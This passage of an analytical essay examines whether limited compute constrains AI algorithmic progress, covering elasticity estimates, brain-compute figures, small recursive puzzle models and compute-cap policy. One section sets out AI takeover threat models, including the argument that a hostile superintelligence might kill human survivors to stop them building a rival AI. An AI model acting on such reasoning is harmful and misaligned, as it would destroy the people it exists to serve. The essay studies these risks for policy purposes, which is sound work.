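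Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that σ is probably higher for AI research. He considers a huge increase in AI researchers with a fixed number of chips, so only some of his arguments apply to people who have lost their chips.

Industries adapt to changes in their inputs over time. Most estimates of how easily one input can replace another cover short periods, and those for longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. A group with few chips would have years to learn to stop experiments early, reuse old results and choose tests more carefully. It could also concentrate on work that takes little compute. Davidson expects researchers to switch to whichever route suits the inputs they have.

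Another argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A group that kept experimenting on models of the same ability would need ten doublings to make up for a thousandfold cut in compute. The gain disappears if the group uses each improvement to train a more capable model, because its experiments then need more compute again.

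Davidson points out that economic estimates are based on the number of workers and leave out how clever or fast they are. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. This gives less reason to expect progress from a small group, such as the survivors of a disaster. They could not expect to have only the best researchers, and they would need chips to run AI systems that could do the work instead.

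He also observes that the usual estimates come from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varies only about twofold, so applying them to changes of many orders of magnitude is extremely risky. The same risk applies to the thousandfold cut. People could in principle replace computers completely by doing the arithmetic themselves, but a million people each doing one operation a second would need about 32 years for 10^15 FLOP, which the server does in a third of a second.

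Davidson thinks the most likely value of ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1. He bases this on how fast he thinks progress could become with unlimited researchers and fixed compute. With a σ of 0.83, progress could reach at most about 32 times its present speed, and he finds much lower limits implausible. He describes the work as a rough note and says further research could change his mind.

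Under Davidson's range, the thousandfold cut in compute would leave only 1% to 3% of research effort. Someone can therefore expect a fixed supply of chips to barely restrain a large new workforce at first, and still expect research to collapse if the chips disappear. With the Cobb-Douglas form and equal weights, having a thousand times as many researchers would make research 32 times as fast, and cutting compute to a thousandth would slow it by the same factor.

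### The choice of starting point

These calculations all assume that today's laboratories have a balanced mix of researchers and compute. If σ is below 1, the result depends heavily on that assumption. With a σ of 0.7 and equal weights, the cut leaves 0.4% of research effort. If laboratories have more chips than their staff can use well, compute should get a smaller weight. A compute weight of 0.1 would leave 9% of research effort, while a weight of 0.9 would leave only 0.1%.

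Starting the calculation in an earlier year gives an implausible result. The formula treats researchers and compute alike, so a laboratory in 2012 could have used a σ of 0.7 and equal weights to calculate that unlimited chips would make its research at most five times as fast. Experimental compute has since grown by several orders of magnitude, far more than the number of researchers, yet laboratories keep buying chips. Either compute and researchers replace each other more easily than a σ of 0.7 implies, or the formula is wrong for changes this large.

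Defenders of a low elasticity can reply that larger models also need larger experiments. On this view, laboratories had to buy far more chips to keep running the same number of useful tests, so compute never became abundant. The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model makes this assumption, and in it a group that is content with small models avoids most of this constraint.

AI laboratories today pay researchers high salaries and also spend heavily on chips, which suggests that a little more of either researchers or computing power would still be useful to them. But this spending reflects only the value of small changes in each, so it is only weak evidence about a laboratory with a thousandth of the compute.

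### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company where each employee had 30 AI copies that could do the same work and think 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much labour, but its compute would keep growing at the usual rate.

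The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. Most said the main limit was the time needed to run experiments. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

We can convert these guesses into rough elasticities by multiplying labour by 900 in the formula, with equal weights and λ set to 1. A twofold speedup implies a σ of 0.5, and a twentyfold speedup implies a σ of about 0.93. With those values, the thousandfold cut in compute would reduce research effort to between 0.2% and 2% of its original level. If extra researchers duplicate one another's work, the same guesses imply a higher elasticity and a smaller loss of research effort.

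The interviewees also thought that the limit depends on experiment size. For small experiments, writing the code usually costs more than running it, so faster programmers could test many more ideas. Large experiments benefit less from faster programming, because researchers have usually removed most of the bugs at smaller scale. A single elasticity for all AI research doesn't capture this difference. People who run only small experiments may be limited more by their own time than by their chips, as the speedrun contributors METR interviewed were.

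They disagreed about the possible savings from better planning. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that random variation in the results limits any further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a company that could pick those more often would progress much faster. One also warned that some methods fail in small models but work in large ones.

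The five interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks, so the sample is small and biased. They also answered a question about having more labour, and people may judge a loss of compute differently. A researcher who has always had thousands of chips may find it hard to imagine working with eight.

### A randomised experiment

Existing data cannot settle how far researchers can replace experiments, because staff, compute, wages and model sizes all changed together. An experiment could vary one input at a time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare what they discover. Because this would be expensive, the paper also suggests using AI agents in place of human researchers. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with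 twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

However, doubling an input is a poor way to measure the elasticity. The table shows what the formula with equal weights predicts when the number of researchers doubles and when compute is cut to a hundredth.

| σ | Research effort with twice the researchers | Research effort with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 35% |
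| 1 | 1.41× | 10% |
| 0 | 1.00× | 1% |

Managers could hardly tell 1.41× from 1.47×, but even a fairly crude experiment should reveal the difference between 35% and 10%. Testing a cut would also take less compute than testing an increase. A laboratory could give some teams a hundredth of their usual compute for six months and lose little except the researchers' time.

The hard part would be measuring what the teams discover. Important improvements are rare, so a few dozen teams might produce too few to compare. Teams with little compute could also borrow ideas from colleagues with more compute, which would make small budgets look more productive than they are.

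The laboratory would also have to choose the scale at which to judge the results. If it tested every discovery on its largest models, teams with small budgets would probably do badly, because they could not have checked whether their methods work at that scale. Testing each discovery at the largest scale the team's budget allowed would instead measure what people with few chips can find for their own use.

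## Whether a much cheaper kind of AI could be found on small machines

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from language models, most of them Transformers. A different kind of AI might need far less compute, and then a small group could perhaps both invent it and train it. The main reason to think so is the human brain. The argument has four steps:

1. People learn language, science and practical skills with a brain that runs on about 20 watts.
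2. Published estimates of the brain's computation make a lifetime of learning comparable to a modest training run.
3. A learning method far more efficient than today's therefore exists.
4. If that method runs on little hardware, experiments on it are cheap, so a few people could find it.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI modelled on the brain, argues for a version of this idea in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and that human-level AI will need something like one gaming graphics chip, even for training. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. He uses GPT-4, trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, as the reference point, so the new method would need about 2×10^22 FLOP, or ten weeks on the eight-H100 server.

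### How much the brain computes

The brain's power use is well established, but it reveals little about how the brain learns. Carlsmith (2020) calculates in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* that physics would allow an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts to perform about 7×10^21 FLOP a second, millions of times his best guess for what the brain's abilities require. What the brain implies about AI on small machines therefore depends almost entirely on how many operations the brain needs.

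Carlsmith's main method counts the electrical pulses, called spikes, that neurons send each other through connections called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives roughly 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so together they receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike received gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. He also scaled up from parts of the brain that computers can partly imitate. The visual cortex gave 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP a second, and the retina gave 10^12 to 10^20.

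After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a second is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%.

Byrnes chooses lower numbers at each step. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he calls 10^14 a very conservative upper bound. He argues that running the brain's algorithm should take far fewer operations than simulating its neurons, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. He suggests this difference might save a factor of 100, but admits he gives no justification for the number.

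Twenty years is about 6.3×10^8 seconds, so each estimate implies a training budget.

| Brain's computation per second | Total over 20 years | Time on the server |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP, low end of Carlsmith's main range | 6×10^21 FLOP | 3 weeks |
| 10^14 FLOP, Byrnes's upper bound | 6×10^22 FLOP | 7 months |
| 10^15 FLOP, Carlsmith's best guess | 6×10^23 FLOP | 6 years |
| 10^17 FLOP, high end of Carlsmith's main range | 6×10^25 FLOP | 600 years |

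Carlsmith's best guess is about a fifth of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. That is a modest run for a large laboratory, but one server would be enough only if the lower estimates are right.

Today's chips may also be badly suited to the brain's method. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post points out that each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, while graphics chips are fast mainly at multiplying matrices with few zeros. The commenter estimates that imitating the brain on such chips would take 10^17 FLOP a second. Memory could be a problem too, because 10^14 synapses at one byte each need 100 terabytes, and the server's eight chips have 0.64 terabytes.

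Byrnes replies that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He first put the limit at about 10 gigabytes, then raised it to 100 after a reader reminded him of a man who had memorised some 9,000 books. He still gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer could run human-level AI a few years after people learn how to build it. His biggest doubt is that researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain a lot of computation, and use more chips instead.

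### Whether the brain's method is more efficient

By Carlsmith's best guess, a person's brain uses less than a hundredth as much compute in its first twenty years as the largest training runs. At the high end of his range, it uses about as much. This range is too wide to establish that the brain learns with much less compute. It's also unclear what to compare, because a language model stores more facts than any person knows, while a person can learn an unfamiliar job with little practice.

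There is better evidence that people need less data than AI models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

Larger models learn more from the same text, but the scaling law limits how far this can go. When a model has the best balance of parameters N and tokens D for its compute, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If N became infinite, the term A/N^α would vanish, and a smaller amount of text, D′, would give the same loss:

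B/D′^β = A/N^α + B/D^β

Using the balance condition to replace A/N^α gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this ratio is about 8.5, so even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth as much text. People manage with less than a ten-thousandth. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

A method can need little data and still use a lot of compute. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a reply to Byrnes, argues that most known ways to learn from fewer examples do more computation on each one. The program EfficientZero V2, for instance, learns to predict what will happen in a video game and uses the predictions to plan. After about two hours of play per game, it scored above the human baseline on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did this by planning many moves ahead and repeatedly reanalysing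 old games, both of which take extra computation.

The reply's author also objects that comparisons of text ignore the other things children learn from, estimating that by age 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading model's training text contains. The author doubts that anyone could train human-level AI with less than a thousand times the compute of the best consumer chip.

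Byrnes answers that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are just as intelligent, so this visual data cannot explain human ability. He adds that his low estimate depends mainly on how much the brain computes, not on how little data it needs. But estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 10,000 even within Carlsmith's main range.

### From existing to being found

The computation in a lifetime of learning corresponds to one training run. The figures above don't include the experiments that produced the brain's design, which evolution carried out over hundreds of millions of years. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each. This is far too small to list the strength of every synapse, but it could hold many details of the design, including innate rewards such as hunger and curiosity.

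Byrnes thinks researchers can avoid repeating evolution's search because the design is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he believes they all run roughly the same learning algorithm. But he writes that nobody knows how the cortex works, despite decades of research and billions of dollars. This is strong evidence that a method can be very hard to find even when a working example is available to study.

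His best-known estimate is that, once the new kind of AI has produced impressive results, it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. The estimate excludes the work needed to get those first results, which he thinks is most of the total. He doesn't estimate how many people it would take to find the method. In 2025 he guessed that superintelligence was "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

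He also expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines, rather than become independent researchers. Models have since done original research, including OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication, so a large laboratory's models might discover a method that needs less computing before a small team does.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects in the comments that people will build a crude version of any new method before an efficient one. The first version to match top experts might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. Even on Byrnes's upper bound for the brain, that would be 6×10^25 FLOP, or 600 years on the server. Someone with a large cluster could see such a method work and then spend years reducing the compute it needs, while a group with one server might abandon it because it seemed useless.

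Another commenter points out that evolution improves designs in small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many innovations that each helped on their own. If so, a small team could test them one at a time on simple tasks. But people copying a finished design can add its parts in a different order than evolution did. A third commenter notes that someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece might see nothing move until the last piece is in place. In that case, small experiments would not show researchers whether they were getting closer.

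In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that researchers usually get close to the best possible version of a method quickly. He cites the slow gains within the Transformer line as evidence, though not strong evidence. He also expects a method that needs little compute to improve faster because researchers could test changes more often. This faster improvement is plausible once the method works, but it does not help anyone choose which of many untested methods to pursue.

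### When everyone had little compute

For most of the history of AI, all researchers had small computing budgets, yet they invented much of what developers now use. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics of backpropagation, the backward calculation used to adjust a network's parameters. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986 with experiments on tiny networks. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced LSTMs in 1997 and tested them on artificial memory problems.

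These small experiments showed that the methods worked, but not that neural networks would eventually beat the alternatives. Many researchers preferred other approaches until neural networks had faster chips and larger datasets in the 2010s, which made their advantage obvious. The value of reasoning training was also hidden at small scale.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argues that ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Neural networks did poorly for decades because they need many calculations at once, and ordinary processors did them one after another. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to suit them. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

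If Hooker is right, good methods may have lost out only because they don't suit graphics chips. This makes it more likely that a cheaper method exists, but less likely that people with an H100 server will find it, since they would be testing ideas on the same kind of hardware that held those methods back.

The most famous success of that period is AlexNet, an image-recognition network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton. In a 2012 contest, its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took five or six days on two consumer graphics chips and used about 5×10^17 FLOP, which the server could do in under three minutes.

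Three people using gaming hardware built AlexNet, which changed the direction of the field. But its basic design and training method dated from the 1980s, and a workstation from the mid-1990s, at about 10^8 operations a second, would have needed around 150 years to train it. The team also needed 1.2 million photographs that other researchers had paid thousands of people to label. AlexNet shows that a small team can make a breakthrough on cheap machines, but those machines first had to become thousands of times faster.

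In other cases, the hardware existed long before the ideas. Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 with about 3.5×10^19 FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of 2005, IBM's BlueGene/L, could have done that much arithmetic in about a day and a half, yet GPT-2 appeared only in 2019. A way to process language with far less computation was therefore possible for many years before anyone found it. The comparison somewhat overstates what was possible on the older machine, because researchers used a large language model to help choose nanochat's training text.

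A similar calculation for mice is less encouraging. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person. If its brain does a thousandth as much computation, Carlsmith's best guess implies about 10^12 FLOP a second, which one of the chips used to train AlexNet could reach. Researchers have had chips this fast on their desks since about 2010, but nobody has built a program that learns as flexibly as a mouse. If such a program could run on one of these chips, a shortage of hardware does not explain why nobody has written it.

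In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build human knowledge into their programs. General methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually outperformed those programs in each field.

Sutton's examples are evidence against clever shortcuts in a world where computing keeps getting cheaper. He adds that if computation stayed constant, using human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance", so his lesson is weaker for people with a fixed supply of chips. It also doesn't rule out the method Byrnes has in mind, which would also be a general learning method and would improve with more chips.

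### Small recursive puzzle models

In 2025 two very small models beat much larger ones on difficult puzzles, which seemed to support the case for a method that needs less computing. Both work recursively, repeatedly passing their output through the same network to improve an answer.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a design taken from the brain and 27 million parameters in two modules. A fast module updates its intermediate results on the puzzle several times, then a slow module uses them to revise the overall answer. This cycle repeats, and the whole sequence of cycles can run up to 16 times. During training, a program checks the answer after each run and adjusts the model, a technique called deep supervision.

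The researchers used only about 1,000 training examples for each kind of puzzle. One test was ARC-AGI-1, in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Their model scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Training for this test took about a day on eight graphics chips.

Later analyses suggest that the brain-like structure contributed little. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, found that using two modules raised the score only from 35.7% to 39.0%, while deep supervision raised it from 19% to 39%. On hidden puzzles, the model scored 32%. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) concludes that most of the gain may come from repetition rather than the hierarchy.

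*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced both modules with a single two-layer network called the Tiny Recursive Model. Training it for ARC took about three days on four H100s, or a day and a half on the server. The paper won first prize for papers in the ARC Prize contest, according to the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

| | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
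|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 5 to 7 million |
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 55% | 87% |
| Hard mazes | 75% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 8% |

Much of the improvement came when Jolicoeur-Martineau ran backpropagation through a full cycle, which raised the new model's Sudoku score from 56.5% to 87.4%. Wang, Li and colleagues had run it through only the last steps of each cycle to save memory, and had defended this as closer to biology. Doubling the number of layers lowered the score to 79.5%, probably because a larger network memorises a small set of examples too easily.

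The models do benefit from repetition. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five designs on hard Sudoku puzzles. Those that reused their own output made steadily fewer mistakes over 16 steps, while an ordinary Transformer still had more than 30 of the 81 squares wrong. But the central idea was not new, since one of the successful designs was the Universal Transformer, which Google researchers and others published in 2018.

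The models also get more practice than the small number of examples suggests, because rotating a grid or swapping its colours turns one puzzle into many. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that the Tiny Recursive Model's scores also depend on combining many attempts at each puzzle. The model learns a separate label for every ARC puzzle, so unlike a person, who can start on a new puzzle at once, it has to train on the puzzle's examples before it can solve it.

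Large language models have since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2. The studies of small recursive models, including the one from September 2026, still test them on Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and none reports a model that learned language, programming or general knowledge. One researcher with a few chips could improve greatly on a new design within months, but so far the gains apply to puzzles with short, exact answers, such as Sudoku, which an ordinary program can solve in a fraction of a second.

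## What survivors with little hardware could still discover

The case of a few survivors with a few chips comes from an argument about why a hostile AI might kill people too weak to fight it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writes that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch people closely enough to stop them. MIRI's *The Problem* also gives the risk of a rival as a reason to expect extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and Soares's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), made a similar point on a podcast, according to the news site ForkLog.

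Other researchers doubt that a powerful AI would need to kill people for this reason. Paul Christiano replies under Soares's post that an advanced civilisation could make people almost harmless using less than a trillionth of its resources. He finds the argument more plausible for a weak AI, which might have no other way to be sure that people were harmless. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at about 25%. He attributes most of that to the side effects of rapid industrial growth, and only about 5 percentage points to killing as a way to take or keep power. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* describes a view that remote groups would pose no threat unless they started to rebuild civilisation.

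None of these writers estimates how much AI research a small group could do after a catastrophe. Soares seems to have in mind a humanity that still has most of its laboratories and chips. Any estimate for a small group therefore has to be inferred from what companies, academics and contest entrants have done in an intact world.

### Chips, people and files

The eight-H100 server performs about 10^23 FLOP a year and draws up to about 10 kilowatts, which a small diesel generator can supply. The survivors could not replace it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only ASML builds. They add that AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. Careful owners could probably make them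 last longer, but the chips might still fail before a decades-long research programme is finished.

Skilled people would be scarce too. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. Even if the number is 50,000, that is about one person in 160,000, so a few hundred survivors chosen at random would probably include none. But some useful work requires less expertise. Three students set one of the NanoGPT speedrun's records, and by METR's estimate all 82 records took about one person-year of work. Ten people could put in that many hours in about five weeks.

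The survivors' files would fit on one hard disk. The server can complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about five weeks, which is enough to train a model with 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. Those tokens are roughly 0.7 terabytes of text, which would leave room on the disk for the main papers and programs.

The most valuable file might be a finished model, because the server could copy DeepSeek-R1 in hours but would need 40 years to repeat its training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the best open models take up about 1 terabyte. The server's chips have 0.64 terabytes of memory, so the group would have to store the parameters less precisely or use a smaller model.

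An open model could write code, suggest experiments, choose training text and teach smaller models. But it would run on the same eight chips as the experiments, so if it ran half the time, the group would have half as much compute for training. The agents that did best in the speedrun tests also relied on closed models, which the survivors would not have.

### What the survivors would lose

Companies' unpublished methods would disappear with their data centres and staff. Their records of what failed, which papers usually leave out, would disappear too. The survivors would have to repeat many of those failures to learn the same lessons.

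Much practical knowledge is never written down. The research group AI Impacts describes knowledge of how to run power grids and make chips as local, hard to record, and passed on through apprenticeship. Training large models probably depends on similar knowledge. Even published results can mislead, as the faulty scaling law of 2020 did.

The survivors would also stop receiving new ideas from outside. METR attributes only about 14% of the speedrun's gain (measured in logarithms so that the shares add up) to the contestants' own inventions. Once the survivors had used every idea in their library, they would have to rely on inventions of their own.

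Finally, nobody else would test the group's discoveries on large models, as Moonshot did with Muon.

### How long a thousandfold gain would take

The server could run many small experiments. The nanochat program can train a model to GPT-2's level in three hours, so the group could train eight such models a day, or about 240 a month. With 1,000 H100s, the group could train about 30,000 a month.

Catching up with the frontier is much harder. A year of the server's time provides about a thousandth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP training run, so the group would need algorithms a thousand times as efficient to match that run with a year of training. At a growth rate of g times a year, this takes

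ln(1,000) / ln(g) years,

which is about 6.3 years if g is 3. A group with 1,000 chips has about 1.3×10^25 FLOP a year and needs only an eightfold gain.

| Rate of progress | One server (1,000× gain) | 1,000 chips (8× gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, a common estimate for the whole field | 6 years | 2 years |
| A doubling every 13 months, with compute held at 10^18 FLOP | 11 years | 3 years |
| 1.57× a year, from public methods and data in small runs | 15 years | 5 years |
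| 30% a year, Byrnes's estimate for the learning algorithm alone | 26 years | 8 years |
| A doubling every six years, at 10^18 FLOP without the switch to Transformers | 60 years | 18 years |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, which is about 2.5× a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take a little over seven years. This figure is closer to the survivors' situation than most estimates because the target is a small model, although some of the gain probably came from tuning for that one target.

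Forethought's 13-month figure is probably too optimistic for survivors, because they would already have Transformers. The last row of the table may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out better training data.

All of these rates come from a worldwide field with thousands of researchers, so a small group should expect to take longer. How much longer depends on whether new ideas keep getting harder to find. In the later part of the speedrun, each 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours of work. If that rate held, which METR doubts, a thousandfold gain would take about 11,000 hours of work, or eight months for ten people.

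If the return to research is instead 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as much research as all the work before it. Starting from the speedrun's one person-year, a thousandfold gain would take about a thousand person-years, or a century for ten people. Progress may be even slower, because the speedrun also relied on years of published research that the calculation doesn't include.

The speedrun's record settles little about gains this large, since the estimates range from eight months to a century. Economic estimates don't narrow the range much either. They put research effort after a thousandfold cut in compute at anywhere from a third to a thousandth of its earlier level.

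The table also assumes that the server spends a whole year on the final run and does no experiments during that time. If the group reserved half of its compute for experiments, it would need another doubling of efficiency. That would add about eight months if efficiency triples each year, and more than two and a half years if it improves by 30% a year.

Long before it could match a 10^26 FLOP run, the group would want to train something better than the open model it had inherited. For a one-year run on the server to match R1's training, algorithms would have to become 40 times more efficient. That would take 3.4 years if efficiency tripled every year, or 14 years if it rose 30% a year. A group with 1,000 chips could match R1's training compute in about four months with existing methods.

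For years, people with one server would therefore get more from improving the inherited model than from training a new one. They could train it further on chosen problems or train smaller models on its answers. This work would be useful, but the group might learn little about pretraining from it.

Even matching a 10^26 FLOP run might not produce the kind of rival Soares describes. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training particularly dangerous abilities would require.

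### Discoveries within reach

The surest gains would come from combining and tuning published methods. Researchers usually compare a new method with a standard baseline, so most combinations of recent methods remain untested. Ablations by Gundlach and colleagues showed that the joint effect of such methods is also hard to predict from their separate gains.

Suppose the group collected 100 published changes worth trying, which form 4,950 pairs. The speedrun's small model trains in 77 seconds, so the server could test every pair once in four and a half days. All 161,700 combinations of three would take about five months. Testing every pair at GPT-2's level would take 20 months, so the group would have to screen ideas on the small model and then retest the best ones at larger sizes.

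Survivors could also discover new methods, if the benefits appear in small models. These include faster programs for the same calculation, filters for training text, optimisers, and small networks for puzzles.

A new design as important as the Transformer might also be easy to test, since the Transformer's advantage shows up in very small runs. The group would still have to think of the design, and its computing budget is a poor predictor of whether it would. The same is true of a brain-like method that needs far less compute, if one exists.

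### Discoveries the group could make but not confirm

Some methods would look promising on the server, but the survivors couldn't tell how much they would help a large model. They could measure how a new design's gain grows with compute up to 10^22 FLOP, as researchers did for mixture-of-experts models, but a 10^26 FLOP run is 10,000 times larger. The trend might continue that far, level off or reverse.

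The missing test matters only if the survivors find more chips or want to know whether their discoveries would let someone else build a much stronger system.

The group could use its inherited open model to test methods for teaching models to reason, but it could not test them on stronger models.

### Discoveries out of reach

Other discoveries depend on seeing problems that don't occur on small machines. According to Patel and Han, many improvements to model design prevent failures in large training runs. People who never start such a run would not see these failures and would have no reason to look for a remedy. The same is true of faults in software that coordinates thousands of chips.

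The group also could not use a teacher stronger than its best inherited model. It could not discover methods that help only above 10^23 FLOP unless it found a theoretical reason to expect the benefit.

With 1,000 chips, many of these limits would move. The table gives the time each job would take, counting only arithmetic.

| Job | One server | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One training run of 10^22 FLOP | 5 weeks | 7 hours |
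| The original experiments on multi-token prediction | Nearly 4 years | 11 days |
| The reported experiments behind all 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue | Nearly 15 years | 6 weeks |
| One training run of 10^24 FLOP | 10 years | 1 month |
| One run the size of DeepSeek-V3's | 33 years | About 3 months |

A group with 1,000 chips would have about half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. It could confirm most of the methods that had only looked promising in tests on one server, at least for models up to the size of a large one from 2024. It would need far more electricity and more people able to maintain the system, so survivors are less likely to manage this than to keep a single server working.

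In the pessimistic case, then, the survivors would be limited to the algorithms already published. They could still improve their models for some time, because those methods can be combined in so many untested ways. In the optimistic case, they would match the later speedrun contestants, who doubled training speed about once a year. They would probably start closer to that pace, while they still had unused papers, and slow down as they came to depend on their own inventions. They would also inherit the speedrun's code, which already includes some of the easiest combinations.

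### Whether a cap on compute also needs limits on research

Governments considering limits on AI development face a similar question. If small experiments are enough to keep improving algorithms, a cap on training compute will gradually stop limiting what people can build.

MIRI's researchers think this would happen. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also require groups of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, to be in monitored facilities, and restrict research that makes general AI systems more capable. Scher and colleagues published the proposal again in conference proceedings in July 2026, where they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

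Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for them. First, if the compute needed for a given ability steadily falls 3× a year, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, until ordinary consumer computers became a concern. Second, a sudden jump in progress might come with little warning. They cite an estimate by Ho's team that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by 7.2×, equal to about two years of progress. Third, an entirely different kind of AI might need much less compute.

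Barnett, who also works at MIRI, reaches the same conclusion in *The Closing Window*. He cites estimates of progress from 3× to 60× a year, and thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. At the highest rate, progress would reach a thousandfold in under two years. But that estimate can include distilled models, which learn from stronger ones, so it may overstate progress in a world where the strongest models had stopped improving. The case for limits on research also draws on Barnett's earlier finding that half of the innovations he studied could have been made under a cap of eight H100s.

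Forethought argues that this case is weaker than it looks, because the measured improvement of 3× a year depended partly on growing compute. Under a fixed cap, methods would improve more slowly, and governments would have less need to restrict research. To hold ability constant for five years, governments would have to lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 4×10^21 if methods improved 3× a year, to 4×10^22 if they improved 2× every 13 months, or to about 3×10^23 if they improved 30% a year.

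However, Forethought's 13-month doubling time applies at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap. The same calculation at 10^22 FLOP, using the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, gives a doubling about every 8 months, no slower than the usual estimate for the whole field. Scale-dependence alone therefore does little to protect a cap set that high. The better argument for Forethought's conclusion is that most of the gain came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which nobody can make again.

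That argument also doesn't refute the other two reasons. Researchers might find another improvement as large as the Transformer while compute is capped, and the history of language models is weak evidence of how much compute a different kind of AI would need.

Forethought also expects plans that slow research while compute keeps growing to be hard to sustain, because more compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to notice. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would raise the largest training runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. A method that gives a 3× gain today might give a 100× gain in a much larger run. Larger runs could also make new kinds of improvement possible.

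MIRI and Forethought disagree mainly about how fast methods would improve under a fixed compute cap, and nobody has measured this between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Researchers could train models with the published methods of different years at several budgets in that range and compare the results. They could make the first comparison, at 10^22 FLOP, on one server in about ten weeks.
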